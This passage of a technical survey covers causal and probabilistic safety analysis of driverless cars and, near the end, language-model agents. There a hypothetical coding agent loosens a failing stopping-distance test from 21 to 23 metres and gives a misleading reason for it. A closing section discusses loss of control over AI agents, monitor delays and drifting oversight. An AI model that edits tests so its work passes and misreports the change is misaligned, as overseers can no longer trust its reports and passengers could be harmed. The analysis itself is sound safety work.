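0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.051 if every brake is sound.

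These are the correct rates of 14.4 and 5.1 per cent, even though the investigators have no data on attacks. The method does need both cars with sound brakes that failed to react and cars with faulty brakes that reacted properly. If every faulty brake led to a failed reaction, one cell of the table would be empty.

### Where the formula fails

The result depends on the graph having no arrow from the attack to the reaction and no arrow directly from the brake to the collision.

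Suppose an attack also disturbs the pedestrian detector, raising the chance of a failed reaction from 50 to 90 per cent with a faulty brake and from 10 to 50 per cent with a sound one. The true collision rates under intervention are now 17.6 per cent with a faulty brake and 8.3 per cent with a sound one, but the formula gives 21.2 and 5.4 per cent. It overstates the brake's effect by about 70 per cent because it attributes some of the attack's effects to the brake.

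The formula instead understates the effect of a brake fault if the fault also affects collisions by another path. A worn brake might lengthen the stopping distance even when the car reacts in time. If this adds five percentage points to the collision rate of every car with a fault, the true rates are 19.4 per cent with a fault and 5.1 per cent without one, but the formula gives 16.4 and 7.1 per cent.

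No amount of accident data would reveal this second error, because exactly the same records could arise in a case where the formula is right. In that case, the brake has no other path but attacks are more dangerous than assumed, causing a collision in 64 per cent of cases after a failed reaction and 24 per cent otherwise. Without an attack, the rates are 19 per cent and zero. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves a related result for studies of intermediate steps, where the data cannot be used to judge whether the necessary assumption is credible.

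According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), researchers have rarely used the front-door adjustment in practice, perhaps because its conditions are hard to meet. Those conditions are especially doubtful in Farahmand's example, because an intruder who can tamper with the brake may well be able to tamper with the detector too. Farahmand's calculation shows engineers and security experts how to combine their knowledge, but it would be weak evidence in a real investigation unless somebody had checked what the attack could reach.

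Engineers can check some of the missing arrows directly. They can measure the stopping distance of a faulty brake on a test track, and security staff can repeat a known attack in a simulator to see whether the detector still works. If doubt remains, they can calculate a range for the effect instead of a single figure. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) does this by letting an assumption fail in up to a stated proportion of cases. A larger proportion can widen the range but never narrow it. If every value in the range means the faulty brake makes collisions more likely, the manufacturer has good reason to repair it even without knowing the exact effect.

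Some researchers use programs to derive the causal graph from data. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) produced a graph for each of 200 simulated driving scenarios and checked whether the estimated effects stayed the same when the data changed. In one scenario, the car accelerated with other vehicles to its right, one ahead and one behind, and the vehicle behind caused a collision. Stable estimates are reassuring, but a graph that omits hidden attacks could also produce them if those attacks stayed the same.

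### What caused one particular crash

A collision rate of 14.4 per cent does not explain why a particular car hit a particular pedestrian. The obvious test for a suspected cause is whether the crash would have happened without it, but this test can fail when there are several causes. Suppose two parked vans each hide the pedestrian from the car's camera. If only one of the vans had been there, it would still have hidden her and the car would still have hit her, so by this test neither van was a cause.

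Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causality* handles cases like this by considering combinations of causes. Investigators can rerun a crash with one van missing only in simulation. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) uses the theory to explain crashes in LiteRacer, a simple program in which a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with round obstacles, using a laser scan of the car's surroundings.

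For each crash, they looked for a *sufficient explanation*, a smallest set of obstacles that would cause the same crash if all the others were gone. They counted a crash as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle. Otherwise, removing one obstacle might send the car into a different one, and they would find an explanation for the wrong accident. They also excluded obstacles the car had not yet seen.

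The simplest method is to simulate every possible set of the obstacles the car saw, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of sets. The researchers therefore developed a faster search:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, simulate each case and note which removals change the outcome.
2. Give each obstacle a score for *responsibility*. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash scores 1, one that must be removed together with another scores 1/2, and so on.
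3. Start with an empty track and put the obstacles back in order of their scores until the crash happens again.
4. If a smallest set is needed, test the sets contained in the one just found.

They tried the methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. These are the median numbers of simulations when the first step used 200:

| Obstacles | Every set | Faster search, with step 4 | Faster search, without step 4 |
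|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

On tracks with 15 obstacles, the faster search with step 4 needed about a third as many simulations as trying every set. For every crash, it found an explanation of the smallest possible size, typically three obstacles, although the method does not guarantee the smallest size. Without step 4, the typical explanation had seven or eight obstacles. On tracks with few obstacles, trying every set needed fewer simulations than the faster search.

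The number of random removals also affected the results. With 100 removals instead of 200, the search without step 4 needed only 109 simulations for 15 obstacles, but its explanations typically contained nine or ten obstacles. With the same 100 removals, the search with step 4 needed 1,261 simulations, more than trying every set would have needed.

The figures in the King's College London study show a saving of about one order of magnitude at best, and only for the less precise explanations, not the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the university's press release, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026). The release also suggests that algorithms may now explain some driverless car crashes automatically for the first time, but *ACAV* (2024) had already presented a tool that identified causal events in 94 per cent of 110 recorded crashes from a driving simulator. When its developers caused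 crashes by adding known faults to the driving software, the tool correctly identified causal events in 96 per cent of those due to prediction errors and 86 per cent of those due to planning errors. The King's study is new in a narrower sense, because it uses actual causality to find minimal explanations of such failures.

### From explaining a crash to preventing it

An explanation that is enough to reproduce a crash may not show how to avoid it. In the example above, one van and the pedestrian are sufficient for the collision, but removing that van alone would not prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore also look for a *necessary explanation*, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash. They keep the obstacle the car hit in place, since removing it would be an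 uninteresting answer. In the example, the necessary explanation would be both vans.

Their guided search needed fewer simulations than trying sets in order of size in every setting they tested, but the reduction varied widely. In one LiteRacer setting with 18 obstacles, the average number of simulations fell from 447 to 97. On a curved road with 19 obstacles in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, it fell only from 340 to 324. The King's results on small LiteRacer tracks may therefore not show how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

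Another limitation of the original method is that it treats each obstacle as either present or absent, when a van, for example, could also be parked half a metre further back. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), by Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, extends the search to moving obstacles as well as removing them, and gives higher scores to obstacles that need to move only a short distance to change the outcome. In one crash, five obstacles had the top score under the old method because removing any of them would have prevented the crash. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that were sufficient for the crash.

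All three studies explain crashes in terms of obstacles and treat the neural network as a black box. Such a search might identify the pedestrian and other objects on the road as causes of the Tempe crash, but it could not identify the rule that made Uber's software discard her past positions. Engineers would have to model the software's parts as variables too. For example, they could replay the crash with a correct list of pedestrians in place of the detector's output. If the car then stopped in time, that would be evidence that the detector's errors contributed to the crash.

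Courts and insurers may also want to know how much each cause contributed. *Formal Liability Apportionment in Autonomous Systems* proposes using causal models to divide liability. Its results are close to *Shapley values*, which are an established way to divide a joint outcome among its contributors but take a lot of computation. A court would still have to decide what each party should have done, because a causal model cannot determine that.

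### Feedback and changing attacks

A standard causal graph has no loops, so it cannot directly represent the many feedback loops in a driving car. To represent the loop in which hard braking tilts the camera away from the pedestrian, the analyst has to include a separate copy of each variable for each moment. Braking at 0.1 seconds then affects the image at 0.2 seconds, which affects braking at 0.3 seconds. A graph containing the image, the detector's list and the braking force needs 90 variables to cover three seconds at ten images a second.

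Elimelech and colleagues avoided this by linking the obstacles directly to the outcome of the whole drive. They acknowledge that a model with the correct order of events would be more accurate, but say that computing explanations would then take much more computation. Their simpler model can identify which obstacles mattered, but not when the car could still have avoided them.

The calculation for do(sound brake) changes the brake and assumes that everything else, including the attackers, behaves as before. But if the manufacturer makes the brake impossible to tamper with, attackers may put more effort into the steering. Suppose this raises the collision rate during attacks on cars with sound brakes from 14 to 30 per cent. The overall rate would then fall from 9.5 per cent only to 8.3 per cent, instead of the predicted 5.1, and almost three-quarters of the expected benefit of repairing the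 brakes would be lost.

An analyst could add an arrow from the manufacturer's defences to the attacker's choice, but accident records from before the repair would not show how strong that effect is. The attacker costs and game models used with attack-fault trees can give a rough estimate. Farahmand suggests other tools, including probabilistic model checking, but his example treats the attack as a fixed hidden variable.

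### Can deep learning answer "what if" questions?

Farahmand wrote in 2023 that deep learning models can answer "what is" questions but not "what if" or "why" questions. This is true of a neural network trained only to predict collisions from the accident records in his example. It would learn the observed rates of 18.3 and 3.6 per cent, and a larger network would learn the same rates more precisely. The records do not contain the effect of an intervention, so the limitation comes from the data rather than from deep learning.

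His statement is too broad for models that learn from other sources. A language model trained on engineering textbooks may encode how a brake affects a collision, which it can use to answer a "what if" question in words. Researchers have begun to use such answers. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses a model to assess whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. The model receives video of the collision from six viewpoints and the car's planned path, then outputs a yes-or-no answer and its confidence.

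A confident answer from the model can still be wrong, so engineers should treat it as a hypothesis to test. If the model identifies rain as the cause, they can simulate the same drive in dry weather. The King's researchers tested their explanations in much the same way, using simulations in which a neural network was the driver. They did not need the network to explain its own behaviour because they could change the scene and run the simulation again.

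## Models that put the learned component inside the loop

Developers usually judge a pedestrian detector on a *test set*, a collection of labelled images kept out of its training. Such a test leaves out how braking changes what the camera records next. A *closed-loop model* includes this effect by letting the system's outputs change its later inputs. Engineers need such a model to estimate the probability of a crash from a detector's error rate.

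### Why accuracy does not give the risk of a crash

The harm from a missed pedestrian depends on when the miss happens. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector misses someone 60 metres ahead in a single image, the controller still has nearly three seconds to start braking. The same miss at 21 metres delays braking by 1.4 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) compares perception failures in different braking states. In some of its experiments the failures led only to serious accidents, and in others only to minor ones.

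A wrong measurement can be as dangerous as a missed detection. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed detections with errors in distance or speed that make a dangerous situation look safe, such as placing a pedestrian ten metres too far away.

How long an error lasts matters even more. Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10 per cent of images, and the car is in danger only if it misses her three times in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance for any three images is

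0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

But consecutive images look much alike, so whatever hid her in one will probably hide her in the next. If a miss leads to another miss 90 per cent of the time, the chance is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, or 8.1 per cent.

Both detectors would score 90 per cent on a test set. The second starts missing her about once in 90 detections, but then misses her for ten images on average, or one second at ten images a second. Over a two-second approach, the chance of at least three misses in a row is about 1.6 per cent for the first detector and 21 per cent for the second.

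Many cars have a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects for a while after the detector loses them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one that drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a 10 per cent probability, the probability of 14 in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. With the 90 per cent persistence above, it would be 2.5 per cent. A tracker therefore protects much less well against persistent misses than against independent ones.

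The persistence calculation uses a two-state *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such chains to add realistic gaps to a simulated car's detections. Engineers need labelled video to measure persistence, because shuffled images lose the order of the frames. *The missing link* (2021) adds that the relation between single errors and dangerous sequences can change with conditions such as rain, so a figure measured in dry weather may not hold when it rains.

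### Probabilistic model checking

The model checkers that Rushby used to find mode confusion report whether a dangerous sequence of events is possible. A *probabilistic model checker* also calculates how likely it is. The analyst works in four steps:

1. List the *states* the system can be in, such as each combination of distance, speed and braking.
2. List the *transitions* between states and give each a probability.
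3. Replace the camera and the detector with an *error table*, which records how often the detector gave each answer for each true situation in a set of labelled images.
4. State a *property*, such as "the car eventually hits the pedestrian", and have the program calculate its probability.

For a small example, suppose the car takes four images of a pedestrian before the last moment at which it can still stop. The detector finds her more easily as she gets closer. To avoid reacting to false alarms, the controller brakes only after detections in two consecutive images. The percentages show the chance of being in each state after each image:

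| Image | Chance of detection | Not braking, last image missed | Not braking, last image detected | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 3 | 80% | 11.6% | 24% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 86% |

The car fails to brake in time in 14 per cent of cases. If the controller braked after a single detection, the same detector would give a failure rate of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.24 per cent, but the car would also brake for every momentary false alarm.

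This table assumes that the chance of detection in each image does not depend on whether the system detected the object in the previous one. An analyst can model that dependence by measuring the chance of detection separately after a miss and after a detection, since the states already record which came last.

The size of the neural network does not affect the calculation, because the model includes only the network's error table. The number of states does limit the calculation. A model with 100 distances, 50 speeds and 20 recent histories of the detector has 100,000 states, and adding a second pedestrian with 100 possible positions raises this to ten million.

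### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre-line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, receives a colour photograph and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. The researchers divided the positions into five zones and the headings into three, then measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. It chose the right zone 62 per cent of the time and the right heading 70 per cent of the time. The errors in heading were very uneven:

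| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers used the model checker to calculate the probability that the aircraft would either leave the taxiway, defined as straying more than 8 metres from the line, or turn more than 35 degrees.

The first two steps of the published model can be calculated by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns it right with a probability of 27 per cent, mostly because the network incorrectly identifies it as pointing left. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right, and the controller has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning it right again, past the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability of about 1 per cent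 after two steps. If the first turn had been to the left, the chance of a second left turn would have been only about 4 in 100,000.

Nearly all of this risk requires the network to misclassify right as left, which it does in 10.7 per cent of images. It misclassifies right as straight more than three times as often, but that error is usually harmless. If the network correctly places the aircraft to the right of the line, as it does about 66 per cent of the time, the controller still turns left and straightens the aircraft. The controller lets the aircraft carry on towards the edge of the taxiway only if the network also classifies it as on the line. A designer could not tell from overall accuracy which of these errors to work on first.

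Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects a photograph if the network's internal activity resembles patterns that had accompanied errors. It rejected 18 per cent of the images, and accuracy on the rest rose to 66 per cent for position and 76 per cent for heading. The calculated risk of failure fell too. After a rejection the system takes another photograph, and after ten rejections in a row it gives up. If the rejections are independent, this happens about once in 30 million attempts. In fog, all ten photographs could be equally bad, so the system may give up much more often than that.

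The program calculated a probability over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. When the researchers allowed for the statistical uncertainty in the error table, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also assumed that the images encountered in use would resemble those in the data set and occur in the same proportions.

### Changing light and uncertain error tables

That last assumption turned out to matter a great deal. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. Its accuracy on heading was 91 per cent in bright light and 54 per cent in the dark. They built a separate model for each and calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the line over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that almost certainly starts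 in the right position:

| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright day and just over half the figure for a dark one. These results come from a simplified model of an experimental system, so they are not evidence about aircraft in service.

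Watson and colleagues reduce each period to a matrix, which lets them combine periods in any order without repeating the whole calculation. They also give an upper limit on the risk when the order is unknown. If the aircraft starts and ends each period in a suitable state, and the risk in each period is at most ε, the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With a risk of 1 per cent per period, the limit over 50 periods is about 39 per cent.

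In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) dealt with uncertainty in the error table for an automatic braking system similar to the one in the braking example. They ran YOLO11, a widely available object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, and used 181,000 simulated observations to estimate how often the detector recognised a stationary car at each distance.

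Earlier models used a single detection rate for each band of distance, but Cleaveland and colleagues used a range of rates. They calculated a confidence interval for each band, then widened it because the detection rate also varies within a band. Narrower bands need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 72 km/h. It crashed 330 times, so the true crash rate was probably between 62 and 70 per cent. The ranges from the simpler method never included the true rate. Those from their method always did, but they become very wide when the bands are broad. The crash rate should not be taken as typical of cars with automatic braking, because this simple controller released the brakes whenever the detector lost the obstacle.

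Later researchers have also tried to account for changes in the environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) measures how well a model's assumptions hold in a new environment. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks risky actions while the system runs.

### Contracts between components

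Model checkers need the whole system in one model. Contracts, which state what each component guarantees under given assumptions, let engineers examine one part at a time. Two components fit together if the guarantees of the first imply the assumptions of the second. For the car, the contracts might include:

| | Detector guarantees | Controller assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | It reports visible people up to 40 m away | It receives visible people up to 30 m away |
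| Error in position | At most 0.5 m | At most 1 m |
| Age of the image | At most 0.3 seconds | At most 0.2 seconds |
| Misses in a row | At most five | At most three |

The detector exceeds the controller's requirements in the first two lines but falls short in the other two. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second and 2.8 metres during the two additional missed images. It could therefore stop about four metres further on than it should, even though both programs meet their own specifications. Engineers can find this mismatch by comparing the two columns before they connect the programs, and can then make the detector faster or the car slower.

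The detector's assumptions still apply when the parts are joined. If its guarantee of these results holds only in daylight, the guarantee that the car will stop also holds only in daylight, unless another part handles night conditions.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automates such comparisons for requirements about time. Its example is also an emergency braking system. A supervisor chooses a speed every second, and the vehicle follows it to within half a metre per second. The system must keep at least one metre from any obstacle. Even if the supervisor orders a stop, the vehicle may move forward by half a metre in the next second, so the system can meet this requirement only if the obstacle is at least 1.5 metres away. An engineer could easily forget to write down that condition.

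An earlier version of the example assumed that "urgent" and "warning" traffic conditions would each always clear eventually. But the two could alternate forever, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that there will always be another moment when both are clear.

Their program can also calculate the contract that a missing component would have to satisfy. These contracts are safe but sometimes stricter than necessary, and the computation grows with the number of internal variables the program has to remove. The example doesn't include probabilities or a detector that might miss the obstacle.

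### Guarantees for images and language

No manufacturer can prove that a neural network will never miss a visible pedestrian six times in a row. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to formally specify what it means for an image to contain a car. Instead, the training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a rule that fit its training examples.

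Mathematicians can prove that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes by less than a defined amount, such as a limit on the total change in pixel values. These proofs cover some deliberate tampering, but not differences such as a pedestrian's unusual coat. According to the National Academies, they also do not scale to large networks.

Language models raise the same difficulty. If one replaced the remote assistant, a program could guarantee that every reply was either "wait" or "proceed", but no formula defines when "proceed" is the right reply to a video of a confusing junction.

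Some researchers therefore attach probabilities to contracts. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) describe a braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned component and no guarantee. The system uses the middle of the three values. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the values are close to the truth, so the middle value must be accurate however wrong the camera is.

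This proof reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose both guarantees apply in 70 per cent of emergencies. If engineers simulate 3,000 emergencies and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they run all 3,000 simulations in the remaining 30 per cent of conditions and still see no failures, the limit for the whole system falls to 3 in 10,000. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they got by testing the system as a whole with the same amount of computing. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's network, it needs to repeat only the work that depends on that network. However, the result holds only if the sensor makers' promises do.

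*CUBICS* (2026) uses a separate contract for each situation, such as a combination of rain, wind and time of day, and updates the confidence in each contract as evidence arrives. It has tested this only on individual components, not on connected ones.

### Proofs about neural-network controllers

The braking controller in the example is a conventional program, but a manufacturer could train a neural network to do its job. If the network receives only a few numbers as input, mathematicians can sometimes prove that it is safe for every starting position within a range, whereas tests can check only some of those positions.

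The usual method is *reachability analysis*. It starts with a box of possible states and calculates a box that contains every state the system could reach a moment later. Suppose the gap d is between 20 and 25 metres and the speed v is between 13 and 14 metres a second. The network is a single neuron that sets the braking, in metres per second squared, to 2v − d, or to zero if that is negative. Braking is then between 1 and 8. After a tenth of a second, the gap is between 18.6 and 23.7 metres, and the speed is between 12.2 and 13.9 metres a second. The program repeats this until the car has stopped. If no box includes a gap of zero, the car is safe from every starting point in the first box.

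The boxes are larger than they need to be. The last one includes a car 18.6 metres away at 13.9 metres a second, but a car that close would have braked hard and slowed to 13.2. These errors build up, and eventually a box may include a crash that cannot happen. Programs reduce the problem by splitting the starting box into smaller ones or by tracking how the variables are related, but both take more computation.

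Network size severely limits what can be proved. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs. TaxiNet receives a photograph of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. Even if a verification program could handle TaxiNet, it would also need a mathematical description of every photograph the camera might take.

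There are two ways around this. One is to put statistical limits on the perception error and use them in the reachability analysis, as Geng and Waite (2025) do in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. In its simplest form, *conformal prediction* ranks errors. If an engineer measures the error on 999 images and takes the 990th smallest, there is a 99 per cent probability that the error on a new image from the same conditions will be no larger. The error depends strongly on where the system is, so Geng and Waite set different limits in different regions. A single limit would have to allow for the larger errors on distant pedestrians even when the pedestrian was close.

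*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that produces observations for each state. The program splits the starting states into cells. In each cell, it first simulates many cases to look for a failure, and also calculates limits on everything the system could do. The proof based on these limits covers only the images that the learned model can produce, so it does not apply to low sun on a wet road if the model never produces that scene.

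### Simulating software and physics together

In a *joint simulation*, engineers run the car's real software in an artificial world. One program calculates how the car and the pedestrian move over a small time step, and another draws the camera's image. The detector processes the image and the controller sends a braking command, which the first program uses in the next step. The simulation can include almost everything that the other methods simplify, such as the car's nose dipping under braking or a processor running late in a crowded street.

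The programs must exchange data often enough, or the simulation will add delays that the real car does not have.

Rendering camera images takes a lot of computation, so some engineers leave out the camera and the detector and add errors directly to the list of people in the scene. The simulation is then only as realistic as its error model. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* simulates a car approaching a pedestrian this way and runs each experiment at least 30 times because the errors are random.

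A joint simulation can include a neural network of any size, but the number of runs limits what it can show. The 500 runs by Cleaveland and colleagues were more than enough to estimate a crash rate of 66 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes in fewer than one emergency in a million, engineers would need about three million runs without a crash. At ten seconds each, those runs would take one computer nearly a year, and they would not show whether the simulator resembles a real street.

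### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can avoid most of those runs with *importance sampling*, which means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in one emergency in 1,000, and the car then hits the pedestrian 2 per cent of the time. Crashes from this cause occur in 2 of every 100,000 emergencies, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably include none.

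If engineers put low sun into half of the 10,000 runs, they can expect about 100 crashes. Low sun is now 500 times as common as in reality, so they count each crash as 1/500 of a crash:

100 × (1/500) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

With ordinary simulation, they would need five million runs to see 100 crashes.

The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Runs without low sun are now half as common as in reality, so each crash among them counts double. One such crash would add 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the figure for low sun. If none happens to occur, the estimate looks precise but leaves out a risk that could be larger than the one it measures. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a good share of ordinary runs and trying several ways of choosing the dangerous ones.

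Engineers can instead use *splitting*, in which they continue only the runs that come close to a crash. This does not require them to name the dangerous condition. If one run in ten brings the car within five metres of the pedestrian, one in ten of those comes within two metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the crash rate is 1 in 1,000. Splitting works poorly if a crash happens without any near miss, such as when the detector never reports the pedestrian.

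In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most informative. This let them evaluate an automated car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulation. The speed-up applies to the traffic situations in their model, and faster testing would not reveal a fault that the simulation did not contain.

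*Falsification* has the simpler goal of finding any crash at all. It is useful for debugging but, as Vin and colleagues note, does not give the probability of a crash.

### What each method represents

| Method | Time | Probability | Physical motion | People | Attackers | Change after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | In steps | Yes | Roughly, as a limited set of states | As a few states, such as "watching" and "distracted" | As choices that the program makes as harmful as possible | Needs a new error table |
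| Contracts | As deadlines and sequences | In some versions | As limits, for example on speed | Only if someone can state what they will do | Only attacks that respect the assumptions | Needs new checks for the changed part |
| Proofs about controllers | In steps or continuously | Usually not | As equations | Rarely | As limited changes to the inputs | Needs a new proof |
| Joint simulation | In detail, including delays | By counting runs | In most detail | As simulated behaviour | As scripted attacks | Needs new runs |
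| Importance sampling | As in the simulation | Yes, including rare events | As in the simulation | As in the simulation | Poorly, because nobody knows how often they strike | Needs new runs and perhaps a new choice of conditions |

These models represent people least well. An analyst can add an operator's mental model to a model checker, but if a remote assistant gradually stops watching the video, the probabilities change during the months the model is supposed to cover.

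A model check would probably be the quickest analysis to update after the manufacturer retrains the detector. Watson and colleagues needed about 80 seconds of computing to build their models of TaxiNet, though somebody first has to collect and label images for each condition. A new error table would still not account for changes in street conditions. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop and begin to step out with less warning, the car will face more emergencies at short range, where missing a pedestrian in a single image can decide whether it stops in time.

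## Analysing language-model agents as part of a larger system

An analyst can represent a pedestrian detector as a table of its errors because the detector has one task and gives one kind of answer. This isn't possible for a language-model agent, which may write a program, run it, search the web and send messages in a single job. Because the analyst knows less about what the agent will do, the people, rules and machines around it matter more.

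Suppose the maker of the driverless car uses a coding agent to maintain the braking controller. Passengers complain that the car brakes for plastic bags, so an engineer asks the agent to reduce needless stops. The agent makes the controller wait for one more image before braking. At ten images a second and 50 km/h, the extra wait adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. An automatic test that requires the car to stop within 21 metres now fails, so the agent changes the limit to 23 metres and explains that the new figure reflects the improved braking rule. A reviewer finds the explanation reasonable and approves the change.

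The next agent to work on the code treats 23 metres as the requirement. After four more changes of the same size, the delay before braking has grown from half a second to a full second, and the car needs 28 metres to stop.

An agent has far more possible actions than a detector, so an engineer who listed in advance how the agent might fail could easily have left out "edits the test". The agent's code, tests and notes can also guide other agents for years, whereas a detector's list of people is out of date within a second. Agents that share a code library or server can affect one another without exchanging messages. Developers also often replace the underlying model, so last year's safety record may describe a different one.

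### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that an AI company uses for its own research and software. It defines *loss of control* as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company has lost control even if it can undo a change, but only after the harm has happened.

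The researchers based the imaginary company on public documents, including the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a California law on the most capable models. They assumed that the company monitors its agents automatically, has people review their code, restricts what they can run and lets staff report concerns. They then looked for what could still go wrong.

They decided against fault trees, partly because control may be lost without a single triggering event. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because there is no agreed way to break a loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate. Other researchers are still working on how to estimate these probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list open questions about quantifying the risks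 of advanced AI.

### Gaps in published governance

Carlucci and colleagues examined the public documents using STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for finding gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to work. For each command in the description, the analyst asks who gives it, what feedback that person receives and how they coordinate with others. If the documents lack an answer, the analyst records a gap instead of assuming a sensible one.

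This identified about 50 gaps. The documents describe everyday safeguards in some detail, so the gaps there are mostly about whether a safeguard is good enough, such as whether monitors that report after 30 minutes are fast enough. The documents contain less about who is responsible. They don't name anyone to update the access rules, assess catastrophic risks and summarise them each quarter, pause or restrict an agent, or report incidents. They describe four automatic safeguards, including a list of commands the agent may run without permission, but not who writes the rules that these safeguards enforce. They also give someone the power to let staff use a new model before a full audit, without giving anyone the power to narrow its use again.

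Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is doing these jobs, and somebody may well be doing all of them. This uncertainty matters most for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires them. The number 50 means little in itself, since another team might divide the same gaps differently.

### Commands that come too late

The STPA models three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent controls the company's code, while the other two control the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has done something harmful. This could happen because the warning reached the team late, or because the team understood the danger in time but took too long to get a decision.

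Carlucci and colleagues collected public figures, including a 30-minute delay before OpenAI's monitoring system reviews an internal coding agent's work. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, or 270 if staff then need another 15 minutes to agree to stop it. A more accurate monitor would reduce this number only if it was also faster.

The company could require approval before any irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and let the agent do everything else without it. Approval would slow some work, but a late command would do less harm. The company would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a series of reversible changes can be hard to undo after other people have built on them.

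### Four ways in which safeguards weaken

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to examine whether safeguards that work as designed could still weaken through ordinary use. They modelled six activities, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting the rules, and considered what would happen if several of them varied in acceptable ways at once.

*Correlated control drift* can occur when the same people influence an agent's permissions, the code reviews and the alarms. Over several months, they grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught a real problem and keep the same review rules while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and all reduce the margin of safety.

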